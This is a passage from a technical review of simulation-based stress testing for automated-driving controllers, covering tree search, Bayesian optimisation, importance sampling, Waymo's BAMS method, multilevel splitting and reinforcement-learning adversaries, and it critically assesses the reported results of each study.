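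Using the lower bound for the final choice is sensible, but using it during the search is riskier because neglecting an action lowers its score instead of raising it. The search may therefore never retry an action after one unlucky result. Requiring a minimum number of visits reduces this risk, but the depth-based switch applies where nodes tend to have the fewest visits.

Over 2,000 runs, searches with the penalties produced a collision 85% of the time, compared with 75.6% without them. They also found more distinct collision trajectories per run (428 against 381), though many of these could be slight variations on one crash. No collisions occurred when the searched vehicle drove normally, which shows that the crashes came from the search. This comparison doesn't test the search against random steering, which might also cause many crashes in narrow, busy streets.

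A separate comparison, also over 2,000 runs, covers the two selection rules and normal driving. Higher scores are better on the first eight measures. The last two are meant to indicate how complex the traffic is.

| Measure | Upper bound only | Upper and lower | Normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −106.66 | −51.63 | −7.46 |
| Lateral acceleration | −12.01 | −4.60 | 0.00 |
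| Emergency braking | −87.51 | −51.17 | −100.00 |
| Sharp turns | −49.97 | −29.26 | 0.00 |
| Speed change | −17.50 | −12.08 | −12.00 |
| Position in lane | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Time to collision | −1.53 | −0.58 | −1.04 |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | −632.45 | −438.88 | 0.00 |
| Total distance driven | 1,851 | 1,886 | 1,845 |
| CO₂ (g) | 33,748 | 29,923 | 26,242 |

The combined method beats the upper bound alone on all eight measures of feasibility, comfort and safety, often by a wide margin. Some of the scores are hard to interpret, however, because normal driving gets the worst score for emergency braking and does worse on time to collision than the combined method, which is meant to cause crashes. Li and colleagues also claim that the combined method has the highest complexity on both indicators, but total distance differs by only about 2%, and its emissions are 11% lower than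 with the upper bound alone.

These runs did not test a learned controller. All the surrounding traffic is rule-based, and a collision counts whenever the searched vehicle hits any of it, even if the other driver could not have avoided it. Li and colleagues suggest learned policies for the surrounding vehicles as future work.

### The same failure again and again

Like a bandit rewarded for every failure, tree search tends to produce variations on a crash it has already found. The reward in adaptive stress testing strengthens this tendency, because after the first failure the search can increase its reward only by finding a more probable one.

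Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, measured how far this goes at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. They asked the tree search for 25 failures. In all 25, the front car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. They then added a reward for trajectories that lay far from the failures already found, measured as the average distance between matching sections of the two paths:

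| Failure | Original reward | With the distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car comes too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

With the added reward, the search found two faults that the original search had missed, although the pedestrian still caused most of the failures. In a separate test with one pedestrian, the team counted a collision only if the car had first broken rules of safe distance and proper braking. This removed most of the collisions the car could not have prevented.

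In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to sample failures in proportion to their likelihood instead of seeking the single most likely failure. If a search could do this, a type of crash that accounts for 20% of real failures would make up about 20% of the sample.

The method needs $v(s)$, the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. This is 1 in a crash and 0 at a safe end. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each action. Dynamic programming computes it backwards from the crashes. The search then chooses each action with probability

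$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Here is an invented example:

| Pedestrian's action | Normal probability | Chance of a crash afterwards | Probability in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 90% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Slow down | 8% | 5% | 27% |
| Stop in the road | 2% | 50% | 67% |

Stopping in the road is the most common choice because it precedes most crashes, but the search still samples the other two.

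The proof that this gives the right proportions is short. Multiplying the probabilities along a run of $N$ steps makes every $v$ cancel except the first and the last:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\frac{v(s_t)}{v(s_{t-1})} = \frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_0)}\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$$

In a run that ends in a crash, $v(s_N) = 1$, and $v(s_0)$ is the overall probability of failure. The expression then reduces to the run's normal probability divided by $v(s_0)$, which is the chance of that run among all failures. A safe run has $v(s_N) = 0$, so it never occurs.

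Corso and colleagues tried this on a left turn across traffic. The controller was again a rule-based variant of the Intelligent Driver Model. They divided positions and speeds into 15 values each, which gives 900 states per car and 810,000 for two cars. Five cars would have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ states, so the team paired the tested car with each of the other four cars, solved each two-car problem separately, and trained a neural network to combine the four solutions. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average log-likelihood of the other cars' actions in those runs.

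| Method | Two cars: failures | Log-likelihood | Five cars: failures | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, normal probabilities | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Random, all actions equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The increase in failures is large, but the results also show that the method is only approximate in practice. With exact values of $v$, every run from a start where a crash is possible would end in a crash. The log-likelihoods in the first and last rows should also match, because the failures that random sampling finds already follow the true distribution, but they don't. Corso and colleagues also didn't count the kinds of crash they found, so their solution to the repetition problem is mathematically convincing but largely untested as a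 way of finding varied failures.

Newer methods try to sample from the same distribution without computing $v$. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model on the runs that came closest to failure, and repeats the training as the runs get closer to failure. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The method handled problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a diffusion model matched the true failures better than cross-entropy sampling, which missed some common kinds of failure and overproduced rare ones.

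Warner and colleagues also used the 2024 method on the lorry. The method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the noise that produced them was much more probable than the noise adaptive stress testing needed, and they describe the failures as more varied. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and the planner was at fault in the other five.

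### Returning to the middle of a run

Tree search repeatedly returns to situations partway through a run. Some simulators, including SUMO, can save and restore their full state. Li and colleagues call this a prerequisite for tree search, but Lee and colleagues showed that a search can instead store the seeds that led to each node and replay them from the start, which works even when the simulator doesn't expose its state.

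Replaying takes little time while the tree is shallow. If the search branches at step 4 of a 50-step run, restoring a saved state would avoid only 8% of the steps, compared with 80% at step 40. The number of runs has a larger effect on the total time. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 runs that Lee and colleagues used for each three-aircraft encounter would take over five and a half hours for a single starting situation.

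Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduced the number of steps needed in a slow, accurate simulator by first finding a crash in a crude one. They then started runs in the accurate simulator just before the crash and trained a neural network to cause it. Each time the network succeeded, they moved the starting point further back. When the crude simulator differed only in how it rounded numbers, this took 57,200 crude steps and 2,840 accurate ones, compared with 46,800 accurate steps for training from scratch. This saves time if a crude step takes less than about three quarters as long as an accurate one. When the crude simulator used longer time steps, the method needed 15,230 accurate steps, a third of the number needed to train from scratch.

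Starting just before the crash requires a simulator that can begin from a state partway through a run. With a learned controller, that state may include the controller's memory, such as a summary of earlier camera images. If the simulator restores the cars but not this memory, the controller may behave differently than it did in the original run.

### Controllers that vary between runs

Replay also fails if the same actions don't always lead to the same situation. Some learned controllers choose their actions partly at random, and software whose components run in parallel can exchange messages in a different order on each run. Lee and colleagues assume that the seed fixes all the randomness in the simulator. If it doesn't, one node in the tree represents several situations, and its average reward combines their outcomes.

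The final result is affected most, because the search keeps the best run it has found. If a sequence of actions causes a crash one time in ten, the search may record it as a failure after a single run. An engineer who replays it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no crash and might dismiss a real fault as a glitch.

Fixing the controller's random seed solves this where the software allows it. Where it doesn't, the tree can store several possible outcomes for each action. Double progressive widening does this while limiting the number of both actions and outcomes, but each extra outcome leaves fewer runs for the others. Replaying the most promising sequences 20 or 30 times each and reporting how often each one ends in a crash takes less computation. Choosing the final sequence by a lower confidence bound also helps, because one lucky result isn't enough to give an action a high score.

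## Bayesian optimisation and the estimation of failure rates

If a controller nearly hits the car in front from a starting gap of 20 metres, it will probably come close from 21 metres too. A bandit with separate arms can't use this similarity, because each run updates only its own arm's average. Tree search pools results, but only from runs that begin with the same actions. Bayesian optimisation uses every result to predict the outcomes of similar scenarios that haven't been simulated yet. It makes these predictions with a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute, and uses them to choose the next run.

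Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, trace Bayesian optimisation back to 1964. Roboticists mostly use it to find the controller settings that perform best, starting with work on a robot's gait in 2007. A tester can use the same mathematics to find the scenario in which a fixed controller performs worst.

### Gaussian processes and GP-UCB

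The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown rewards of all scenarios as jointly normally distributed, with a correlation between any two scenarios that depends on how similar their parameters are. A function called the kernel sets this correlation. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward before any runs and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far the similarity reaches. After some runs, the prediction for an untested scenario $x$ has mean and variance

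$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_0^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_0^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the rewards so far, with the prior mean subtracted. $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tested scenario, $\mathbf{K}$ holds those among the tested scenarios, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the reward across repeated runs of one scenario. The mean is a weighted sum of earlier rewards in which runs near $x$ have the most weight. The standard deviation is small near a tested scenario and rises to $s$ far from all of them.

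Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, turned these two numbers into an upper confidence bound. Their rule, GP-UCB, runs the scenario with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

Take an invented braking family with one parameter, the starting gap. The reward is minus the robustness in metres, so anything above zero is a failure. Before any runs the tester expects a reward of −4, with a standard deviation of 4, and the length scale is 10 metres. Repeated runs give identical results. Two runs are complete: a gap of 20 metres gave −1 (a near miss), and a gap of 40 metres gave −6. Three candidates are waiting:

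| Candidate gap | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Score, $\sqrt\beta = 1$ | Score, $\sqrt\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | −1.17 | 1.86 | **0.69** | 2.55 |
| 30 m | −3.47 | 2.37 | −1.09 | 1.28 |
| 55 m | −4.79 | 3.78 | −1.01 | **2.77** |

With $\sqrt\beta = 1$ the rule follows up the near miss and tests 15 metres. With $\sqrt\beta = 2$ it tests 55 metres, the candidate farthest from both earlier runs. Any driver would call that a waste, since a longer gap is safer, but nothing in this model expresses that. It contains only the assumption that similar gaps give similar rewards. (The tester could add the missing knowledge by making the expected reward fall as the gap grows.)

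If the kernel is zero between every pair of different options, running one option does not affect the predictions for the others, and GP-UCB becomes a bandit algorithm with separate arms.

Srinivas and colleagues proved regret bounds for the rule, on the assumption that the reward really does vary as the kernel describes. For a finite set of candidates $D$ and a permitted chance of error $\delta$, their theorem uses

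$$\beta_t = 2\ln\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}$$

With 100,000 candidates, 90% confidence and 100 runs, $\sqrt\beta$ is 6.9, far larger than either value in the table. For the kernel above and $d$ parameters, the bound on total regret grows as $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^{d+1}}$. This is slower than $T$, so the average regret tends to zero. But with six parameters and 1,000 runs, the expression is about 27,000 even without its constants, and total regret can't exceed 1,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1. Like the UCB1 theorem, this one is little help in predicting what a search will achieve on a realistic budget.

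Other selection rules can use the same predictions. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the Gaussian process and uses it instead of the mean and bonus to choose the next scenario.

### Where the surrogate breaks down

Similarity between scenarios becomes less useful as the number of parameters grows. Suppose one run is informative about a fifth of each parameter's range. Five runs then cover a family with one parameter, but six parameters need $5^6 = 15{,}625$ runs and twenty need about 95 trillion. Real searches need fewer runs because many parameters hardly affect the outcome, and a kernel with a separate length scale for each parameter can largely ignore those.

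Another remedy is to model only part of the scenario family. The TuRBO method searches only a box around the worst scenario found so far, doubling the box's size after a series of improvements and halving it after a series of trials without improvement. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, compared TuRBO with other kinds of Bayesian optimisation on learned driving controllers. It found the most counterexamples in the two driving families with nine parameters, motorway driving and merging.

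A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits sudden jumps in the margin badly. For example, a controller that chooses between staying in lane and changing lanes may switch its choice when a gap shrinks by 10 centimetres, and the margin may drop from 6 metres to a collision. Pass-or-fail rewards change only in such jumps. If the kernel's length scale is long, the model fits a gentle slope across the jump and makes confident, wrong predictions on both sides. If the length scale is short, each run affects predictions only for its closest neighbours, so the search gains little over one with separate arms.

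Categories such as the scenario family have no natural distances between their values. Coding a cut-in as 1, a pedestrian crossing as 2 and a left turn as 3 puts the pedestrian crossing halfway between the other two. A kernel can instead use a separate correlation for every pair of families, but estimating those correlations takes runs from each family. Setting them all to zero is simpler, but it gives each family its own surrogate, and the tester again needs a bandit or an equal split to divide the budget among families.

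### MFBO-Drive: choosing the simulation's accuracy too

A surrogate can also relate a crude simulation to an accurate one. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) uses such a surrogate in MFBO-Drive, a search that chooses both the next scenario and its fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation imitates reality. The search varies fidelity by changing the frame rate of the MetaDrive simulator, which is the number of times per simulated second that it updates the world and applies the controller's commands. The simulator can run at 10, 20, 30 or 60 frames a second, and each run takes 1, 2, 3 or 6 units of computation respectively.

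The controller under test was the learned one supplied with MetaDrive, as in the ScenicRules experiments. Each scenario joins five pieces of road, contains up to 40 other vehicles, and is described by a list of 461 numbers. The search looks for the scenario with the lowest driving score. This score is the share of the route completed times the share of time in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.65 for each collision with a pavement and by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle.

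Osikowicz and colleagues first compared surrogates on 1,000 scenarios, each run at all four frame rates. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The Gaussian process got −20.7, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, got 0.83. They attribute the Gaussian process's poor result to the many inputs and categories, citing a rule of thumb that Gaussian processes work only with fewer than about 20 inputs.

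That explanation is plausible, but the team left every model at its default settings. A Gaussian process with far too short a length scale predicts its prior mean, usually zero, for nearly every new scenario, which alone could produce a very poor $R^2$. The forest's 0.83 may also be too high, because the team split the results at random into training and test data. Unless they kept all four results for a scenario together, which the paper doesn't mention, the forest could often predict a score from the same scenario's score at another frame rate.

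MFBO-Drive's acquisition rule is an upper confidence bound with $\sqrt\beta = 1$, where the mean and standard deviation come from the predictions of 100 trees. The method picks a scenario by its predicted outcome at 60 frames a second, then runs it at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is within a set tolerance of that prediction. One time in ten it uses 60 frames a second regardless, because in early trials the search relied too heavily on runs at low frame rates.

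The budget was 600 units, enough for 100 runs at the highest frame rate, with the first 60 units spent on random scenarios. The two baselines were random search and a Bayesian search with the same forest and the same bonus, both fixed at 60 frames. The team had already run 100,000 scenarios at 60 frames, so they could measure how far each search's worst find was from the worst in the whole set. They repeated every search 50 times. The table gives the estimated chance that a run of MFBO-Drive is closer to the worst scenario than a run of the baseline:

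| Units spent | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against random search | 70% | 70% | 72% | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| Against Bayesian search at 60 frames | 68% | 60% | 53% | 49% | 48% | 48% |

Averaged over the whole budget, MFBO-Drive's shortfall was 36.7% smaller than random search's and 16.8% smaller than that of the Bayesian search at 60 frames. But the advantage over the Bayesian search is statistically clear only at 100 units (p = 0.002), and there is no detectable difference by the end of the budget. Varying the frame rate gets a good result sooner, but it doesn't help a tester who can use the full budget.

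The lasting lead over random search is more interesting for this report's subject, since it comes from an upper-confidence-bound rule on a learned controller.

The random search also had to run at 60 frames a second, though. At 10 frames a second, 600 units would have covered 600 random runs instead of 100, and the team didn't test that baseline. MFBO-Drive benefits from lower frame rates even before it has a model, because its 60 starting units cover about 20 random scenarios at mixed frame rates, compared with 10 at 60 frames a second.

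The case for running simulations at low frame rates rests on a test in which 92.5% of 1,000 scenarios changed their score by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next. Osikowicz and colleagues call these scenarios unaffected, but their scores could still change by nearly 0.15 over the three steps from 10 to 60 frames per second. One collision with another vehicle removes 40% of the score. Scenarios in which the frame rate affects whether the car crashes will therefore mostly be among the other 7.5%, and a search for failures is likely to spend much of its time there.

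They also say they are the first to use simulations that need less computation in this way for testing automated driving. SAVME already used bandits to choose simulator settings in 2023, and Shahrooei and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation with two or three levels of simulator in 2024. Their driving controllers were also learned, using deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Their acquisition rule picks the run expected to give the greatest reduction in uncertainty about the worst scenario's location per unit of computation.

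Using a crude simulator alongside the accurate one reduced the computation per confirmed counterexample by 26% on a motorway and 70% at a roundabout, compared with using the accurate simulator alone. The accurate simulator alone found more counterexamples in the same number of runs, so the savings depend on how much less computation a crude run needs. For the motorway, the team put the ratio of accurate to crude at 14.5, which is hard to explain from the settings, since the crude simulator made 11 updates a second instead of 15 and had 23 cars instead of 25.

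### Why the share of failures is not the failure rate

A good search for failures fails often, and that makes its results useless as a direct estimate of risk. Here is an invented search of 1,000 runs over two families:

| Family | Share of situations on the road | True failure rate | Runs in the search | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes | 98% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 2% | 10% | 800 | 80 |

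About 8% of the runs fail. To get the rate on the road, each family's failure rate has to count in proportion to how often the family occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write this as

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in family $i$ and $Op_i$ is the family's share of real driving. In the example this gives $0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.298\%$. The search's own share is 27 times too high.

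The same reasoning applies to deciding which faults to fix. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the software faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair many such faults and hardly change the risk.

Importance sampling corrects the estimate. If $p(x)$ is a scenario's probability on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the search, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

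$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j \text{ fails}]$$

The search runs the pedestrian family 40 times as often as it occurs on the road, so each pedestrian failure counts as one fortieth of a failure (0.02/0.8 = 0.025). Each braking failure counts as 0.98/0.2 = 4.9 failures. The expected total is $80 \times 0.025 + 0.2 \times 4.9 = 2.98$ failures in 1,000 runs, or 0.298%, which is the correct rate.

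That is only the average over many searches. In 82% of them, the 200 braking runs contain no failure, and the estimate is about 0.20%. One braking failure raises it to 0.69%. If the search had given braking only 10 runs, the weight would be 98. About 99 searches in 100 would give an estimate of 0.2%, and the other would give 10%. The estimate would still be right on average, but a tester who ran one search would almost certainly get a figure that was too low, and could not tell this from the data. If the search never tests braking, weighting cannot correct for the missing runs.

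GP-UCB chooses each scenario deterministically from the results so far, so there is no sampling probability to divide by. A bandit over families is easier to correct, because the concrete scenarios within each family are still drawn at random. The tester can average the results within each family and weight the averages by $Op_i$. These averages still tend to be slightly too low, because the search samples a family less when its average is low by chance, leaving the error in place, whereas a high average attracts more runs, which correct it.

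A simple safeguard is to draw some of the tests as they would occur on the road. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws each test this way with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise draws from the scenarios that a surrogate marks as dangerous. Since $q(x)$ is then at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\epsilon$, which is 10 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The weights can still be very uneven. If the surrogate marks 1% of scenarios as dangerous, a failure among those has a weight of about 0.011, so one failure that the surrogate missed, with a weight of 10, counts as much as about 900 that it predicted.

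Weighting corrects only for how the tests were chosen, not for errors in the simulator. It also requires the frequencies $Op_i$, which change as roads and traffic change. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads, which by itself gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8% to 5.0%. Simulating 50,000 scenarios narrows the interval for the simulated rate to 2.7% to 3.0%. But the simulator may be off by up to 2 percentage points, and allowing for that widens the interval to 0.7% to 5.0%, which is wider than the interval from the road tests alone.

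### Waymo's method: finding failures and estimating their rate

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) presents BAMS, a method built at the robotaxi company Waymo that searches first and samples afterwards. BAMS chooses among 44,911 recorded stretches of driving rather than inventing scenarios. A planner had driven each stretch again in 32 simulated versions, though the paper doesn't say whether the planner is learned. A neural network condenses each recording into 512 numbers, and a second one reduces those to 12, few enough for a Gaussian process to handle.

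Each recording's score is the 25th percentile, across its 32 versions, of the shortest time to collision. A recording counts as a near-accident if its score is at most 0.43 seconds, a threshold the team chose so that exactly 1% of the recordings qualify. To save computation, the low-fidelity option uses only 5 of the 32 versions. Fidelity here therefore means the number of versions run, and both options use the same simulator.

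For each recording, the Gaussian process gives a probability $p(x)$ that it is a near-accident. BAMS picks the runs expected to most reduce the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$ over all recordings per unit of computation. Because $p(x)(1-p(x))$ is largest at $p(x) = 0.5$, the method favours recordings whose classification is uncertain and that resemble many others. GP-UCB would favour recordings with the worst predicted outcome more than BAMS does. The search uses as much computation as 50 full runs, split into 20 at random and then two batches of 15.

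The final stage draws 2,246 recordings with probabilities proportional to $p(x)^{2.5}$ and weights the results. Because these probabilities are fixed before the stage begins, the estimate is right on average even if the Gaussian process is poor. The table's second column gives the share of all near-accidents that the final sample contains. The third gives the variance of the estimated rate, as a percentage of the squared true rate.

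| Method | Near-accidents found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Sampling by difficulty for earlier planners | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Gaussian process, random search runs | 36.8% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian process, chosen search runs | 38.8% | 0.97% |
| Gaussian process, random search runs, both fidelities | 46.0% | 1.4% |
| BAMS (chosen search runs, both fidelities) | **51.1%** | **0.85%** |

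Sinha and colleagues summarise this as finding ten times as many failures as random sampling, with a variance 15 times smaller. The first figure holds, but most of the gain comes from using a surrogate, since a Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen recordings finds more than seven times as many near-accidents as random sampling. Choosing the search runs adds only 2 percentage points with one fidelity and 5 with two. It improves the estimate far more, cutting the variance to about a sixth with one fidelity.

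The factor of 15 overstates the reduction in variance. Drawing 2,246 recordings with equal probability would give a relative variance of $0.99/(0.01 \times 2{,}246)$, or 4.4%, instead of the reported 13.5%. The reported figure is probably higher because the team gave each recording a random score and sampled according to the scores, which makes the weights uneven for no benefit. Compared with ordinary random sampling, BAMS reduces the variance about fivefold, which is still useful because the standard error falls from 21% of the true rate to 9%.

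The exponent of 2.5 may also make the result look better than it is, since the team chose it to minimise the variance on these same recordings. This exponent makes the sampling very uneven. A recording with $p(x) = 0.5$ is about 17,700 times as likely to enter the sample as one with $p(x) = 0.01$, so a near-accident to which the Gaussian process assigned a low probability would have an enormous weight.

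Cross-entropy sampling did badly because it again settled on a few kinds of failure and missed the others, although its later runs were dangerous on average. The comparison leaves out GP-UCB, so it doesn't show how well an upper confidence bound would have prepared the final sample.

### Rare-event simulation

A failure rate of 1% is high for a finished product. When failures are thousands of times rarer, even a large random sample may contain none, which leaves a surrogate with no failures to learn from. Rare-event simulation methods estimate such small probabilities. They include importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which reaches the failures in stages.

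The tester draws, say, 1,000 scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road, runs them and discards the half with the largest safety margins. The tester then replaces the discarded scenarios with copies of the remaining ones, changing a speed or a distance slightly in each copy and keeping the change only if the new run's safety margin is still below the cut-off that separated the two halves. A further acceptance rule keeps likely scenarios more common than unlikely ones. The next round discards the safer half again. If all the scenarios are failures after 17 rounds, the estimated failure rate is $1/2^{17}$, or about 1 in 131,000.

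For $N$ scenarios, $K$ rounds and a discarded share $\delta$, Sinha and colleagues give the relative variance as

$$\frac{K\delta}{N(1-\delta)}$$

which is 0.017 here, a standard error of 13%. The search takes at least 9,500 runs, or about two days at 20 seconds each. Plain random sampling would need 7.7 million runs for the same precision, which is nearly five years. The formula assumes that the altered copies are effectively independent of their originals. If that takes ten alterations per copy instead of one, the total rises to 86,000 runs and 20 days.

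At Waymo's rate of 1%, splitting is less useful. Sinha and colleagues calculate that it would need at least 2,973 runs to match the precision BAMS reached with 2,296, though they didn't run the comparison. Splitting also suits recorded driving poorly, because a recording, unlike a starting gap, can't be altered slightly.

The method relies on near misses to guide the search towards failures. Suppose a controller keeps a generous distance in nearly all merges but fails to detect one unusual type of trailer. The scenarios close to that failure look safe, so the first few rounds will probably discard them. The remaining rounds then measure the other failures precisely, but the estimated failure rate omits those involving the trailer.

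## Adversarial road users trained by reinforcement learning

A bandit sampler chooses the numbers in a script, such as when the car ahead brakes and how hard. Tree search chooses a sequence of actions for one starting situation. Reinforcement learning can instead train a policy for the other driver, which is a rule that picks an action at every step based on the current traffic. The tester rewards the policy when the controller under test fails, and can then use the trained policy in situations that did not come up during training.

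*Falsification of Cyber Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes reinforcement learning because earlier optimisers ignored how inputs follow one another in time and often needed many simulations. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) add that ordinary simulated traffic rarely produces situations in which collisions are likely, so an adversary should reveal failures sooner. Koren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for adaptive stress testing.

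### How an adversary learns

*Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) includes a simple case in which the adversary is a car on a single-lane motorway and the controller under test drives the car behind it. At each step, the adversary receives the gap and both speeds and chooses one of three accelerations. It succeeds if the distance between the two front bumpers falls to 4.74 metres, one car length plus 20 centimetres.

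The adversary keeps a table of values $q(x,a)$, its estimates of the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $x$. After each step it corrects one entry:

$$q_{\text{new}}(x,a) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{old}}(x,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V'\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, and $V'$ is the table's highest value for any action in the next situation. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose braking has a value of 2 and earns no immediate reward, but leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 8. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of braking rises to 4.6. Over many runs, credit for a crash spreads back to the actions that led to it, whereas a bandit sampler credits the whole run to its starting parameters. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network,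 which can also estimate values for situations that didn't occur in training.

Qin and colleagues wanted an adversary that obeys traffic rules, so their adversarial car lost 100 points for speeding or nearly stopping and gained 10 for success. They require the penalty to exceed the total reward for succeeding at every step of a run, which with these numbers holds only for runs of fewer than 10 steps. They also prove that training will eventually find any failure that exists, because every action keeps some minimum probability $\varepsilon$. But the guaranteed probability of a particular $N$-step sequence is only $\varepsilon^N$, which is 1 in $10^{20}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20 steps.

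In practice the adversary learned much faster. After 233 runs, both the table and network versions had succeeded in about 55% of their runs. The table version took 11.3 hours for 488 runs, and the network version took 6.9 hours for 853. All three controllers in the paper were rule-based. The motorway controller set its throttle from the gap and the speed difference.

A bandit search of 300 runs at 20 seconds each takes an hour and forty minutes, and its counterexamples are short lists of numbers that an engineer can read. The search can also include reactive road users, since a Scenic script can make a car brake when the follower comes within some distance, and the sampler can vary that distance. But somebody has to think of that rule first. A trained adversary could learn without being given a rule to speed up until the follower accelerates to close the gap, and then brake.

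The other advantage is that a trained adversary can be reused when the tested software changes. In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) consider developers who test every small software change before accepting it. A full search takes too long to repeat for each change, and replaying a recorded failure may not reproduce it if the new version reaches a junction half a second later. A reactive adversary can adjust to the new timing. The paper gives conditions under which an adversary still causes a failure from nearby starting positions or after a limited change in the tested car's dynamics. Retraining a learned controller may well change its behaviour by more than those conditions allow.

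### Soft actor-critic and cross-entropy sampling

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (2026) provides a direct comparison. Oliver Chang (of Santa Cruz, not the Chang of ScenicRules), Vargas and colleagues trained an adversary with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The adversary receives 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controls its own steering and acceleration.

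The adversarial vehicle drives in front of several others and has to make two of them crash without letting any vehicle come too close to itself, so it can't succeed by ramming one. The two scenarios are a platoon in a single lane and a motorway with several lanes. The alternative to reinforcement learning was cross-entropy sampling, which relied on a behaviour template written in advance.

The team averaged four repetitions of 1,000 samples. The hourly figures below are calculated from the reported time per simulation, with each sample counted as one simulation.

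| Measure | Platoon: cross-entropy | Platoon: soft actor-critic | Multi-lane: cross-entropy | Multi-lane: soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 528 ± 41 | 104 ± 49 | 118 ± 6 | 155 ± 8 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| *Counterexamples per hour* | *528* | *51* | *193* | *77* |
| Unevenness of coverage (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Largest gap in coverage (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
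| Severity (higher is better) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Difference from a normal driver (lower is better) | 1.07 ± 0.77 | 0.88 ± 0.61 | 0.09 ± 0.15 | 0.01 ± 0.17 |

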